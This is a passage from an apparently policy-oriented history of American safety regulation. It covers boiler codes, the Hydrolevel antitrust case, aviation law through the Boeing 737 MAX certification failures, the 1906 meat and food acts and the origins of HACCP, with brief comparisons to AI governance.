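The river laws did not cover boilers in factories, in sawmills or on farms. Soon after the 1852 law passed, a correspondent of Scientific American called for a similar system for boilers on land, but no such federal law followed.

Connecticut businessmen founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company in 1866, the year after the steamboat Sultana exploded. It inspected boilers before insuring them, as fire insurers would later do with wiring, and paid for the inspections out of premiums. It had no power over owners who did not want insurance.

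To close that gap, boiler makers founded the American Boiler Manufacturers' Association in 1889. Its committees asked states for inspection laws in 1890, 1891, 1892, 1895 and 1896, but every attempt failed. Legislators worried about the cost to people who used portable boilers on farms and oil wells, and Meier complained that "those needing the inspection most opposed it most violently." He had counted 157 reported explosions in cities and towns from 1886 to 1896 and 1,985 in country districts, about 195 a year in total, although the towns used far more steam power. Insurance may explain part of the difference, since large factories were more likely to buy it than sawmills, but better engineers and city ordinances may also have contributed. Meier was also arguing for stricter specifications that would suit established makers like himself.

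This reverses the politics that Wilson expected of safety law. The manufacturers asked for regulation and their customers resisted it.

On March 20, 1905, the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, was running an older boiler while its two-year-old one was shut down for maintenance, according to the New England Historical Society. The older boiler exploded at about 7:50 a.m. The four floors collapsed onto one another and caught fire with many of the more than 400 workers still inside, according to the City of Brockton's *The Grover Disaster* (2018). Fifty-eight people died. *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905), published in the Hartford company's journal, *The Locomotive*, said the whole country was "profoundly shocked."

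Another factory explosion in Massachusetts followed in 1906, and by the next year the state had a five-member Board of Boiler Rules. Its brief first rules limited pressure (to 25 pounds per square inch for cast-iron boilers) and set requirements for plugs and rivets. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a professional body founded in 1880, assembled the board, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*.

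Other states then began to write their own rules, and a maker who sold across the country might have to meet a different set in each. Meier became president of ASME in 1911 and set up a committee to draft a model code, which the society published in 1914. Like the electrical code, it is a consensus standard, and by 1982, 46 states had adopted it. In 2005, a century after the Brockton explosion, the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, an association of the officials who enforce such rules, ran an article on why South Carolina's new boiler law had taken so long.

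### Which route was faster

Federal regulation on rivers protected everyone exposed to the danger sooner than insurers and engineers did on land. The first effective law came 28 years after the first bill, but it applied to passenger steamboats nationwide at once, and explosions fell the following year. On land, the model code came 48 years after the Hartford company was founded, and adoption took decades more. The company began inspecting boilers within a year or so of its founding, without waiting for legislation, but only for its customers.

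Differences between river and land boilers make this an imperfect test of the two origins. Congress had clear authority over navigation and a limited number of boats to inspect, while land boilers were scattered across thousands of private sites under state law. Passengers were also less familiar with the risk than mill owners were. The land rules needed a disaster too, since manufacturers had lobbied for a decade without success before the Brockton explosion.

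Federal rules also influenced rules on land. Marine Review's *To Revise Law Relating to Marine Boilers* (1904) reported Meier's testimony to a House committee that towns along the navigable waters had based their own boiler ordinances on the federal rules. He complained that those rules had become antiquated. Some of the laws were 25 or 30 years old. The supervising inspectors met only once a year, and few of them were engineers or boiler experts. An inspector in Mobile had refused a plate that his colleague in Pittsburgh had already tested and stamped. Meier sold boilers and so had a commercial interest, but the inspectors had agreed with him the year before that the law needed a full revision. The federal system spread faster but became outdated, while the engineers could revise their code without an act of Congress.

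### Hydrolevel and the misuse of the code

The engineers' independence from government had a drawback, which became clear in 1971. Heating boilers need a device that cuts off the fuel when the water gets too low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades, until a small firm called Hydrolevel won over one of its important customers, Brooklyn Union Gas. Hydrolevel's device had a short delay so that bubbling water would not shut the boiler down needlessly.

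John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. Its chairman, T. R. Hardin, was an executive of Hartford Steam Boiler. The two men helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a cut-off with a time delay met the code. ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, who wrote the reply. It went out on ASME stationery and said that a delay gave "no positive assurance" against a dangerous fall in the water level. But a delay was harmless if the device sat high enough on the boiler. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen told customers that Hydrolevel's product broke the code.

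Hydrolevel complained, and in 1972 the committee conceded that the code did not forbid time delays. Customers still stayed away. ASME later investigated and found that its officials had acted properly. James's part in the original letter came out only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. By the time its antitrust suit came to trial, Hydrolevel had sold all its other assets for salvage value.

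In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held ASME liable, although the society had gained nothing from the scheme. The majority reasoned that only ASME could take systematic steps to stop its volunteers from abusing its name, and that excusing the society when it was unaware of abuse would encourage it not to look. The dissenters noted that ASME answered 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone, and feared that liability for one fraudulent reply could ruin a useful public service.

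The case is closer to capture, as Carpenter and Moss define it, than the steel makers' packed vote on plastic conduit. A McDonnell & Miller executive recommended keeping James on because of his "skill in influencing the various code making bodies", and called this a planned strategy that had helped the firm win more than 70 percent of the market. That is evidence of intent and repetition, but it concerns one product and one section of a code of about 18,000 pages.

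ASME eventually settled for $4.75 million. Texas A&M University's *American Society Of Mechanical Engineering (ASME) Versus Hydrolevel Corp*, a teaching case for engineers, lists the changes ASME made. At least five people, up from two, must now review an interpretation before ASME releases it. ASME publishes its replies to nonstandard questions, which only the committee and the person who asked used to see. Anyone who thinks a reply is unfair can appeal. Staff and volunteers sign a pledge on conflicts of interest, and every committee reviews its own work every two years. Committee members still come from the companies whose products they judge, because those companies employ many of the people who understand boilers.

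## Civil aviation: an industry that asked for federal rules

Aircraft insurers first tried the method that fire insurers had used for electric wiring. From July 1921, members of the National Aircraft Underwriters Association agreed to insure only planes registered by Underwriters' Laboratories. The laboratory published what it describes as the first rules for American civilian aircraft, checked pilots' flying records and health, and offered a yearly certificate of airworthiness. To certify a plane, an inspector watched a pilot fly it, staying on the ground for the inspector's own safety. The country had about 1,200 civil pilots in 1921, according to UL's *Safety Takes Flight*, but over the next four years the laboratory registered only 47 pilots and 44 planes, and certified 11 planes as airworthy.

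The method was less effective in aviation, because few people owned aircraft and few insurers wanted to cover them. Sweeney's *Aircraft Insurance*, presented to a meeting of actuaries in 1928, reports that some insurers paid out twice what they collected in premiums between 1919 and 1921. Most of these insurers left the market. The laboratory also could not build airways or make pilots obey traffic rules.

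### Why the industry went to Congress

Many Americans knew flying mainly from newspaper reports of crashes. Travelers Insurance Company's *Airplanes and Safety* (1921) blamed those reports for the public's doubts and asked for "uniform and stringent laws" on pilots and aircraft. Much of the danger came from "gypsy" pilots, who bought war-surplus planes for a few hundred dollars and sold rides. The Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce, which represented aircraft manufacturers, counted 122 accidents among gypsy pilots in 1922, compared with 12 among established companies, which operated about as many planes. TIME's *Dangerous Gypsies* printed the figures and backed the Chamber's plea for a federal law. The figures came from the gypsies' competitors and don't account for hours flown, but a tenfold gap is hard to attribute to those flaws alone. Stigler's theory also fits, since a licensing law would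 remove the established companies' cheapest rivals.

Private companies also would not carry mail or passengers without financial backers, who saw huge risks and little reward in an unregulated business, according to van der Linden (2002), in *Airlines and Air Mail*. States and cities had begun to regulate aircraft as early as 1908, but a plane could cross several jurisdictions in a day. A 1919 international convention on flying also influenced the United States, according to Seyer (2014), in *Regulating a Global Technology within the American Federalist System*. The country stayed out because the convention was tied to the League of Nations, but came to accept the convention's principles because planes that crossed borders needed common rules.

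Aviation executives began lobbying for federal rules in 1921. Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, called aviation "the only industry that favors having itself regulated by the government." Lee (1984), in *Herbert Hoover and the Development of Commercial Aviation, 1921–1926*, considers this hyperbole, probably meant to enliven a congressman's speech. Boiler makers had asked for inspection laws thirty years earlier. Like the AI companies that now ask for federal law, the aviation companies wanted a particular kind of law. Van der Linden writes that they wanted operating rules for safety, not economic control of their business.

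The law took five years, even though the industry and a cabinet secretary supported it. Bills failed repeatedly, largely because defenders of states' rights objected to federal control of flights within a state. In 1925 Congress let private contractors carry airmail and be paid up to four-fifths of the postage, which drew large investors into aviation. That September the Navy airship Shenandoah crashed in an Ohio storm, and General Billy Mitchell, who wanted a single department for military and civil flying, publicly accused the armed services of criminal negligence.

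President Calvin Coolidge had Mitchell court-martialed and appointed a board under a banker friend, Dwight Morrow, to study aviation. The board recommended federal inspection of aircraft and licensing of pilots, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Calvin Coolidge (1923-1929)*. Congress passed a bill within six months of the board's report. William MacCracken, a Chicago lawyer who had been drafting aviation bills for years, wrote much of the House text. As with the steamboat law of 1852, the accident affected the law's timing more than its contents, since rules for civil aircraft would not have saved a Navy airship.

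### What the 1926 Act required and what the industry gained

The *Air Commerce Act of 1926* made the Secretary of Commerce responsible for registering aircraft, rating their airworthiness, examining pilots and mechanics, setting traffic rules, and publishing the causes of accidents. Anyone who flew without a required certificate or broke the traffic rules faced a $500 penalty. Downs's *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926* explains that, in a compromise with the states, federal licensing covered only interstate and foreign flying, while the traffic rules applied to everyone who used the airways.

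MacCracken became the first head of the new Aeronautics Branch. He issued its first regulations on December 31, 1926, after many conferences with pilots, operators, manufacturers, the armed services and the Post Office, according to *The First Federal Aviation Regulator*, from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the branch's modern successor. The government wrote the rules, but with a great deal of advice from the people it would regulate. Engineers had also finished a 52-page aircraft safety code, which TIME called "a five-year labor".

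A manufacturer who wanted approval for a new model sent the branch blueprints and engineering data. An inspector then checked the factory, a company pilot flew one aircraft, and a federal inspector flew it next. If the aircraft passed, the manufacturer received a type certificate, which covered the design. Without one, the manufacturer had to put every plane through the same analysis and tests, according to *First Type Certificate*. The branch issued 21 type certificates in 1927.

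Besides public confidence, the industry gained taxpayer-funded beacons, emergency landing fields and weather reports, because the Act told the Secretary to "foster" air commerce. Insurers also returned. Sweeney reported that by 1928 new groups of underwriters had entered the market and competition had cut some passenger liability rates in half. Federal licenses gave underwriters a basis for judging pilots and planes, although they still would not accept every licensed transport pilot. Licensing was not the only reason for the change, because air traffic was growing quickly and Charles Lindbergh's 1927 Atlantic flight had made aviation fashionable.

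One department now promoted aviation, regulated it, ran navigation aids and investigated crashes. In 1935 an airliner crash in Missouri killed Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico. The department blamed the airline, while a Senate committee put much of the blame on the department's own radio aids. Congress reorganised the system in 1938 and gave accident investigation to a separate board.

### The Grand Canyon collision

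Thirty years after the Act, crews over much of the country still avoided collisions by watching for other planes. On June 30, 1956, a TWA Super Constellation and a United DC-7 left Los Angeles three minutes apart. Both were outside the controlled airways when they collided at about 21,000 feet over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. A controller had received reports that both planes expected to cross the same line at that altitude in the same minute, but he had no duty to warn them.

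Congress soon voted money for radar and more controllers. It changed the law only after military jets hit two more airliners, in April and May 1958, killing 61 people. Senator Mike Monroney introduced a bill the day after the second collision, and President Dwight Eisenhower signed the Federal Aviation Act that August. The act created a single agency, now the FAA, to manage airspace for civil and military aircraft and write the safety rules. An adviser Eisenhower appointed months before the Grand Canyon collision had recommended such an agency in 1957.

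The industry's 1926 request had secured federal authority over flying, but not the money or unified control to use it well. In the history thesis *Divided by Design*, Woolard (2026) argues that lasting improvements in safety required reorganisations such as the one in 1958. That is plausible but hard to test, because radar coverage expanded in the same years and jet engines, which failed less often than piston engines, came into use.

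### Reports that pilots could make without fear

The later voluntary programmes added to federal regulation without replacing it. In the autumn of 1974 a United crew misunderstood an instruction on the approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but six weeks later a TWA crew misunderstood the same instruction and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

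The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots hesitated to report their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its analysts remove names and other identifying details, look for hazards, and send out warnings. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. NASA has received more than two million reports. The reports show how things go wrong but not how often, because nobody knows what share of incidents people report.

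In 1996, the crashes of a ValuJet plane in Florida and a TWA plane off Long Island killed 340 people. A White House commission then called for cutting the fatal accident rate by 80 percent within ten years. The FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which studied past accidents, chose the remedies likely to save the most lives, and asked its members to adopt them voluntarily. According to the FAA, the fatality risk on American commercial flights fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008.

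That is a large fall, after two decades in which the accident rate had barely improved. But the team does not deserve all the credit. The FAA itself also credits new aircraft and new regulations, including a rule that airliners carry equipment to warn crews of high ground. Fatal crashes were also so rare that a few bad years before the programme could exaggerate the improvement. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) treats aviation's voluntary measures and the nuclear industry's self-policing as models for AI companies, but aviation's volunteers worked alongside a regulator that could ground them.

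Between February 2009 and January 2025, accidents killed two passengers on the airlines that the team covers. Then an Army helicopter hit a regional jet near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Federal investigators found that planes and helicopters had come dangerously close to each other there thousands of times in the preceding three years. The FAA had the data but had not moved the helicopter route.

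### Company employees who act for the regulator

Manufacturers have always done some of the certification work themselves. The 1926 Act let the Secretary accept reports from "properly qualified persons employed by the manufacturers", and the 1958 Act kept a similar power. Under delegated certification, a company engineer examines a design, decides whether it meets a federal rule, and signs the finding on the FAA's behalf. The FAA decides which findings to delegate and is supposed to check the engineer's work. In 2004 Congress's audit office reported that such designees, most of them privately employed, did more than 90 percent of the FAA's certification work.

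For decades the FAA appointed individual engineers and dealt with them directly. A 2005 rule allowed a company to run its own certification unit and to choose and manage the engineers in it. Boeing received that authority in 2009. In October 2018, after lobbying by manufacturers who wanted faster approvals, Congress told the FAA to delegate more.

Later that month, on October 29, a Boeing 737 MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed soon after takeoff, killing 157. In both cases a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. The software, which the manual did not mention, relied on one sensor at a time and could activate again each time the pilots corrected it.

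Boeing's engineers first designed MCAS to move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time, and later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew of the increase, but key certification engineers said they had not known. The FAA had delegated about a third of the certification plans to Boeing early in the project, and close to nine-tenths by late 2016.

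A House committee's 2020 investigation gave the fullest account of the effects of delegation. Some Boeing engineers who were supposed to represent the FAA knew that a company test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a simulated MCAS failure, a delay that Boeing itself considered catastrophic, but they did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of such representatives reported feeling undue pressure. FAA managers had also overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favor on other safety questions. Because this happened more than once and manufacturers had lobbied for looser oversight, the pattern comes closer to Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture than the abuses of the electrical and boiler codes do.

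Delegation was one of several causes of the two 737 MAX crashes. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA officials who set training requirements, which could have happened under any system. A jury acquitted the only one of the two who was charged. Lion Air had fitted a badly calibrated sensor to the first plane that crashed. After that crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX could have 15 more fatal accidents over the fleet's lifetime if nothing changed, and the agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The FAA grounded it three days after the second crash, after most other countries had.

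Few critics proposed abolishing delegation. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that doing all the work itself would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Company engineers also know their designs better than any inspector can. The problem at Boeing was that the people making findings for the FAA depended on Boeing's managers for their careers, and about 45 FAA staff oversaw a unit of about 1,500 people.

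### Reforms since the crashes

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each person a manufacturer picks to act on the agency's behalf, and managers who interfere with their work face penalties. Manufacturers must disclose systems that can move the flight controls without a command from the pilot. The FAA may not delegate findings about critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

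The MAX had returned to service by then, with MCAS comparing two sensors and activating only once. In February 2024 an expert panel created by the Act reported that Boeing had made it harder to interfere with its FAA representatives, but that managers could still retaliate against them. A month earlier a fuselage panel had blown out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had left off four bolts. Nobody died, and the failure was in manufacturing rather than design. Investigators blamed Boeing's training and oversight, and also faulted the FAA's inspections.

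Boeing has regained some of the powers the FAA delegated to it. The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificates for individual MAX planes in 2019 and for 787s in 2022. In September 2025 the agency let Boeing issue some of them again, with Boeing and federal inspectors taking alternate weeks. The FAA had also renewed Boeing's authority to run its own certification unit for three years from June 2025, so in 2026 Boeing engineers are still signing findings on the government's behalf.

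## The 1906 food and meat laws: campaigners, exporters and large packers

Aviation companies wanted a federal law because passengers and investors did not trust flying. Chicago's big meat packers were in a similar position in the 1880s, but they had to reassure European governments instead.

### Inspection for foreign buyers

A few Chicago firms, led by Armour, Swift and Morris, had made meat cheaper by slaughtering animals on disassembly lines and sending the carcasses east in refrigerated railway cars. They also exported large amounts of pork. Between 1879 and 1883 Italy, France and Germany banned American pork, mainly because they feared trichinosis, a disease caused by parasitic worms in undercooked pork. American meat exports fell from $134 million in 1881 to $69 million in 1882, according to *Playing the Defense* (2024), a free-market history of the inspection laws by the economist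 Patrick Newman. Some American pork did carry the worms, but the bans also suited European farmers.

The large packers also faced opposition at home. In *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection*, the economist Gary Libecap (1992) traces both the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 and the meat inspection law of 1891 to the fears of local slaughterhouses, which were losing business to cheaper refrigerated beef, and of farmers who sold cattle to the large packers. Butchers' associations claimed that Chicago beef came from diseased animals. In 1889 they asked twenty state legislatures to require inspectors to see animals alive before their meat could be sold in the state. This apparent health rule would have excluded every carcass shipped from Chicago.

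The packers were slow to support federal inspection because asking for it might look like an admission that their meat was unsafe. They changed their minds once they saw they could present it as a guarantee. In 1890 Congress ordered the inspection of some exports, after a lobbyist for Armour had persuaded it to allow inspections in Chicago instead of at the ports. The law did not require inspection at slaughter, so European countries kept their bans. The 1891 Act put government inspectors, paid for by taxpayers, into every plant that exported and required a microscope test for hogs. Six European countries lifted their bans by the end of 1892, according to the historian Gabriel Kolko, in *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963).

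American consumers benefited less from the law. A packer who did not export could ship uninspected meat to other states, and inspectors checked only the animal, not what the plant later did with the meat. The big packers also wanted the government to inspect their small competitors, because they lost money whenever an inspector condemned a carcass, while uninspected rivals did not.

### Fifteen years of failed food bills

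Other foods had no comparable federal inspection. Nearly every state passed a law against adulterated food between 1880 and 1900, but only half of these laws assigned an agency to enforce them, according to Law and Libecap's *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* (2006). Out-of-state manufacturers could avoid the laws by shipping goods in their original, unopened packages.

The best-known campaigner for a federal law was Harvey Wiley, chief chemist of the Department of Agriculture, whose bureau had published studies of adulterated food since 1887. In the early 1900s he fed borax and other preservatives to volunteers from the department's staff, who became known as the "poison squad", and recorded the effects on their digestion. The trials drew a lot of attention, but doctors and chemists who testified to Congress in those years disagreed about whether borax did any harm, and there was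 little evidence that factory food was poisoning many people.

Women's groups gave the campaign most of its popular support. The General Federation of Women's Clubs lobbied for honest labels, and Wiley often spoke at club meetings. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union wanted controls on patent medicines, secret-formula remedies that anyone could buy, because many contained alcohol. The national association of official agricultural chemists backed Wiley. Some state regulators did not, either because a federal law might make them redundant or because they thought he was too close to certain manufacturers.

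Some businesses supported federal food laws and others opposed them, often for reasons that had little to do with health. Dairy farmers had already obtained a federal tax on margarine in 1886. Makers of cream-of-tartar baking powder wanted a food law that would put cheaper powder made with alum at a disadvantage. Distillers of straight whiskey, in Kentucky and a few other states, wanted labels on blended whiskey to disclose its contents. Firms that sold across the country complained, more reasonably, about conflicting state laws. The director of a Chicago wholesaler told senators that "it requires a lawyer for each State" to know the rules.

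Each of these groups had opponents strong enough to stop a bill. Corn and hog producers wanted the bill the Senate passed in 1892 because cheap lard often contained cottonseed oil, but cottonseed-oil producers blocked it in the House. By 1900 no wording could satisfy both kinds of baking powder maker. Patent medicine manufacturers fought any bill that covered their products, and so did the newspapers that depended on their advertising. The House passed a bill in December 1902, but in March 1903 the Senate declined to consider it.

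In the autumn of 1905, Collier's magazine helped break the deadlock with a series of articles by Samuel Hopkins Adams. He reported that popular remedies contained alcohol, opiates and drugs that could damage the heart, and estimated that Americans would spend about $75 million on them that year. Wiley's chemists analysed the remedies for campaigners. The American Medical Association's journal reprinted the articles. Doctors, who competed with the remedies for patients, lobbied Congress, and women's groups sent petitions. On February 21, 1906, the Senate passed a food and drug bill 63 to 4.

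Law and Libecap tested the effect of the press articles by comparing the Senate's votes in 1903 and 1906. In 1903, senators from states with a large patent medicine industry or with blended whiskey distilleries were less likely to support the bill, while the strength of a state's temperance union made no significant difference. By 1906 the union's strength mattered and the two industries' opposition had faded. Senators from the four straight whiskey states were about 40 percentage points more likely to vote yes in both years. So the press seems to have helped a scattered public outweigh the industries that had blocked the law, though some businesses still supported it for commercial reasons.

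One weakness of this evidence is that the 1906 result may partly reflect which senators were absent. Only four senators voted no, yet the analysis counts 29 percent of its cases as something other than a yes. Most of those must be senators who did not vote.

### *The Jungle* and the Neill and Reynolds report

Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* came out as a book in February 1906, too late to explain much of that month's Senate vote. Law and Libecap attribute the new Republican support for the bill to pressure from President Theodore Roosevelt after the novel appeared, but Roosevelt had already asked Congress for a food and drug law in December 1905.

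Sinclair, a socialist, had spent seven weeks in Chicago's stockyard district in 1904 and wanted readers to care about the workers. Readers cared more about his descriptions of mouldy sausage and filthy floors. He wrote that he had aimed at the public's heart and hit its stomach by accident. Meat sales fell.

Roosevelt despised Sinclair and later wrote that three-quarters of what Sinclair had said was false. The Department of Agriculture sent its own investigators, who accused Sinclair of deliberate misrepresentation. They found, for instance, that only one man had ever fallen into a vat, and that workers had recovered the body. But the department ran the inspections, so it had an interest in defending them. Roosevelt also sent two outsiders: Charles Neill, the Commissioner of Labor, and James Reynolds, a lawyer who had worked in a New York settlement house.

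Reynolds and Neill (1906), in *Conditions in Chicago Stock Yards*, reported as fact only what they had verified themselves in two and a half weeks. Workers shovelled meat from dirty wooden floors and climbed onto the tables where they handled it. A freshly killed hog fell from its rail and slid into a men's privy, and two workers hung it up with the other carcasses without cleaning it. In one plant a heap of scraps for "potted ham" contained pigskin and bits of rope. Two plants were reheating old canned goods to relabel them, and one plant's stock was more than two years old. Canned meat was labelled as having passed inspection under the 1891 Act, although no inspector had checked it since slaughter.

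The packers replied that Neill and Reynolds knew nothing about slaughterhouses. Thomas Wilson, the general manager of Morris & Co., told a House committee that blood and offal had upset their "fine sensibilities". They were inexperienced, and Neill's testimony suggested that he sometimes confused the ordinary horrors of slaughter with bad hygiene. But the rest of their report makes it hard to dismiss them on that ground. They thought the inspection of carcasses careful and conscientious, and found that workers kept the meat fairly clean until it reached the cooling room. Reynolds had visited a spotless slaughterhouse in New York, so the dirt in Chicago was not inevitable. Roosevelt told the committee's chairman that he saw no significant disagreement between their findings and the department's (*Letter from Theodore Roosevelt to James Wolcott Wadsworth*, 1906).

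On May 25, before Roosevelt published the report, the Senate passed, without opposition, a meat bill from Senator Albert Beveridge of Indiana. Beveridge wanted the packers to pay for inspection and to put a date on every can. Wadsworth's committee rejected both ideas. Roosevelt threatened to release the report unless the House gave way. When it did not, he sent the report to Congress on June 4 with a message supporting a fee of at most eight cents an animal. He argued that if the government paid, Congress could defeat the law at any time by voting too little money, and would be tempted to do so once the public lost interest.

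Wilson told the committee that the packers had no objection to as many inspectors as the government liked, "provided we do not have to pay for them." After a stalemate, the Senate gave in on both the fee and the dates. The food and drug bill had been waiting in the House since February, and the meat scandal probably helped it pass there in June, by 241 votes to 17. Roosevelt signed both laws on June 30, 1906.

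### What the laws required and what the packers won

The two Acts worked in different ways:

| | Meat Inspection Act | Pure Food and Drug Act |
|---|---|---|
| When officials acted | Before sale, by examining each carcass in the plant | After shipment, by testing samples |
| What firms had to do | Admit inspectors and meet sanitary rules | Avoid adulteration and false labels, and disclose alcohol, opium and certain other drugs |
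| Who had to go to court | The packer, if he wanted to fight an inspector's decision | The government, to seize goods or punish a seller |
| Who paid the officials | Taxpayers, starting with $3 million a year (the earlier peak was $800,000) | Taxpayers, through the small budget of Wiley's bureau |

The large packers benefited from the meat law. The government paid for inspection, the packers did not have to date their cans, and smaller competitors that sold across state lines had to have inspectors in their plants too. George Perkins, a partner of the banker J. P. Morgan, wrote to Morgan that the law would "practically give them a government certificate for their goods". The law did not cover meat that stayed within a state, and even in 1944 federal inspection reached only 68 percent of the country's meat output.

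Small packers did worse than large ones. Newman reports that the number of firms in interstate trade fell from 923 in 1906 to 300 in 1910. Rebuilding an old plant to meet the sanitary rules cost a small firm proportionately more, and the Department of Agriculture made some firms stop selling across state lines because it considered them too small to justify an inspector. Roosevelt had worried that a shortage of public money would weaken inspection, but for these firms it meant being shut out of interstate trade.

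Newman concludes that the law drove small competitors out of business, but his figures come from the trade press. Kolko's count, which seems to cover the whole industry, shows the number of packing companies growing by 52 percent between 1899 and 1909. Many of the firms missing from Newman's figures may have gone back to selling within their own states, where federal inspection did not apply.

### Reformers' victory or big firms' law

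Most historians before Kolko treated the meat law as a victory of Sinclair and Roosevelt over the packers. Kolko argued that the big firms had wanted federal inspection for twenty years because of their exports, and that by 1906 they were "warm friends of regulation", especially of regulation that fell on small competitors. He doubted that the bill could have passed almost unanimously if the packers were as powerful as people said and had really opposed it. He also quotes the minutes of a meeting that August, at which the Secretary of Agriculture promised the packers the most severe inspection on earth, to loud applause from them.

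The timing of the law also counts against Kolko's account. The big packers had resented their uninspected rivals for years, and if they could get whatever law they wanted, they would hardly have needed to wait for a novel that cut their sales. They did not write the Beveridge bill, and they fought the parts that suited them least. Newman shares Kolko's suspicion of the packers but finds that they never lobbied for a government-run cartel. He describes them as acting defensively, letting others propose rules and then changing those rules to suit themselves. This fits the record better than the simpler accounts in which either the reformers or the packers got their way. Reformers got a law that covered sanitation and processed meat, which the 1891 Act had left alone, and the packers decided who would pay for inspection.

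Campaigners deserve more credit for the Pure Food and Drug Act, although Kolko is right that much of the food industry supported it. Stigler's theory predicts the whiskey states' votes fairly well but the outcome poorly. Wiley enforced the law in ways that favoured straight whiskey and foods without preservatives. Roosevelt, who put saccharin in his coffee and resented Wiley's view that it was dangerous, appointed a board of scientists in 1908 to review such disputes. Wiley eventually resigned, and his successors had no close ties to the firms he had favoured. Law and Libecap conclude that the businesses that had lobbied for an advantage mostly did not gain a lasting one.

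### A law the courts narrowed and a law that lasted

In *United States v. Johnson* (1911), a case about a supposed cancer treatment, the Supreme Court ruled that the Pure Food and Drug Act banned false statements about what a medicine contained, but not about what it could cure. Congress responded in 1912 with the Sherley Amendment, which covered false claims of a cure but required the government to prove fraud, so a seller who said he believed in his remedy was hard to convict. In 1914, in a case about bleached flour, the Court held that the government could not ban a food merely because it contained an added poison. The government had to show that the additive might make the food harmful.

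As a result, Law and Libecap find, the bureau never successfully regulated the patent medicine industry, which had provoked much of the public outcry. It did better with food, where it gave manufacturers technical advice and certified the quality of some products, but only when firms also stood to gain. Congress replaced the Act in 1938 and later made drug companies prove their claims before selling a drug.

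Many people expected the meat law to fail too. *In Roosevelt's Name We Bust Trusts* (Junod, 2005) reproduces a period cartoon in which tiny inspectors examine one another while a figure representing the packers hides bribes behind his back. But packers could not ship meat across state lines without the inspectors' approval, so officials did not have to win a lawsuit each time they found bad meat. Exporters also valued the inspection mark because foreign buyers trusted it. The system has lasted, and federal inspectors still work in American slaughterhouses in 2026.

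It is harder to say how much illness the meat law prevented. There seem to be no reliable figures for sickness from meat before and after 1906, and Law and Libecap found little evidence of widespread poisoning from dressed beef or canned meat before then. Tuberculosis in cattle declined in the 1920s and 1930s, but mainly because the government paid farmers to destroy infected animals. Even Newman, who thinks better refrigeration and local slaughter would have reduced the danger anyway, accepts that federal regulation improved the quality of meat. Inspectors could see dirty floors and diseased organs but not bacteria, a gap the government did not seriously address until the 1990s.

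Sinclair thought his reputation for cleaning up the country's meat was "mostly delusion". Kolko writes that the stockyard workers Sinclair had set out to help got cleaner uniforms, and that those who caught a disease now lost their jobs.

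## Hazard control in meat plants: a company method made compulsory after an outbreak

The method that the government eventually adopted against the bacteria that meat inspectors could not see came from the space programme.

### Why testing the finished food was not enough

In 1959 the food company Pillsbury began making bite-sized foods for space flight, working with the US Army's laboratories at Natick, Massachusetts, and with NASA. A sick astronaut could endanger a mission, so NASA set strict limits on bacteria. Manufacturers then had to test so much of the food that little was left to eat, according to *Happy 50th Birthday to HACCP* (Stier and Sperber, 2009).

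If one package in 1,000 carries dangerous bacteria, a laboratory that tests 60 packages has about a 6 percent chance of finding a bad one. To be 95 percent sure of finding one, it would have to test about 3,000, and each test destroys the package.

The Army already used failure modes and effects analysis for weapons, in which engineers list the ways each part could fail and what would follow. From 1963 NASA required Apollo contractors to find and control possible points of failure in a similar way. NASA counted food as critical to the mission, according to its *How the Moon Landing Led to Safer Food for Everyone*. Howard Bauman, Pillsbury's microbiologist, and Paul Lachance of NASA therefore examined each step of production for ways that contamination could enter, and put checks at those points. The result was Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points, or HACCP (pronounced "hassip").

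### A worked example for ground beef

*E. coli* O157:H7, a strain that can cause bloody diarrhea and kidney failure, lives in the intestines of healthy cattle and can get onto meat during slaughter. Grinding then carries it from the surface to the inside, where light cooking may not kill it.

At a plant that buys beef trimmings, grinds them and packs the result, managers first list the hazards. Next they find the critical control points, the steps where they can prevent a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. Each point needs a measurable limit, a way to monitor it and a planned correction. Every plant has to justify its own limits.

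| Step | Hazard | Limit | Monitoring | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving | *E. coli* on the trimmings | A negative test certificate for every lot | A clerk checks each delivery | Refuse the lot, or send it to a plant that will cook it |
| Grinding and storage | Bacteria multiply in warm meat | Meat stays at 40°F or colder | A worker takes the temperature every hour | Hold all meat since the last good reading and repair the cooler |
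| Packing | Metal from a worn blade | No package sets off the metal detector | A worker runs a steel test piece through the detector every hour | Recheck all packages since the last successful test and replace the blade |

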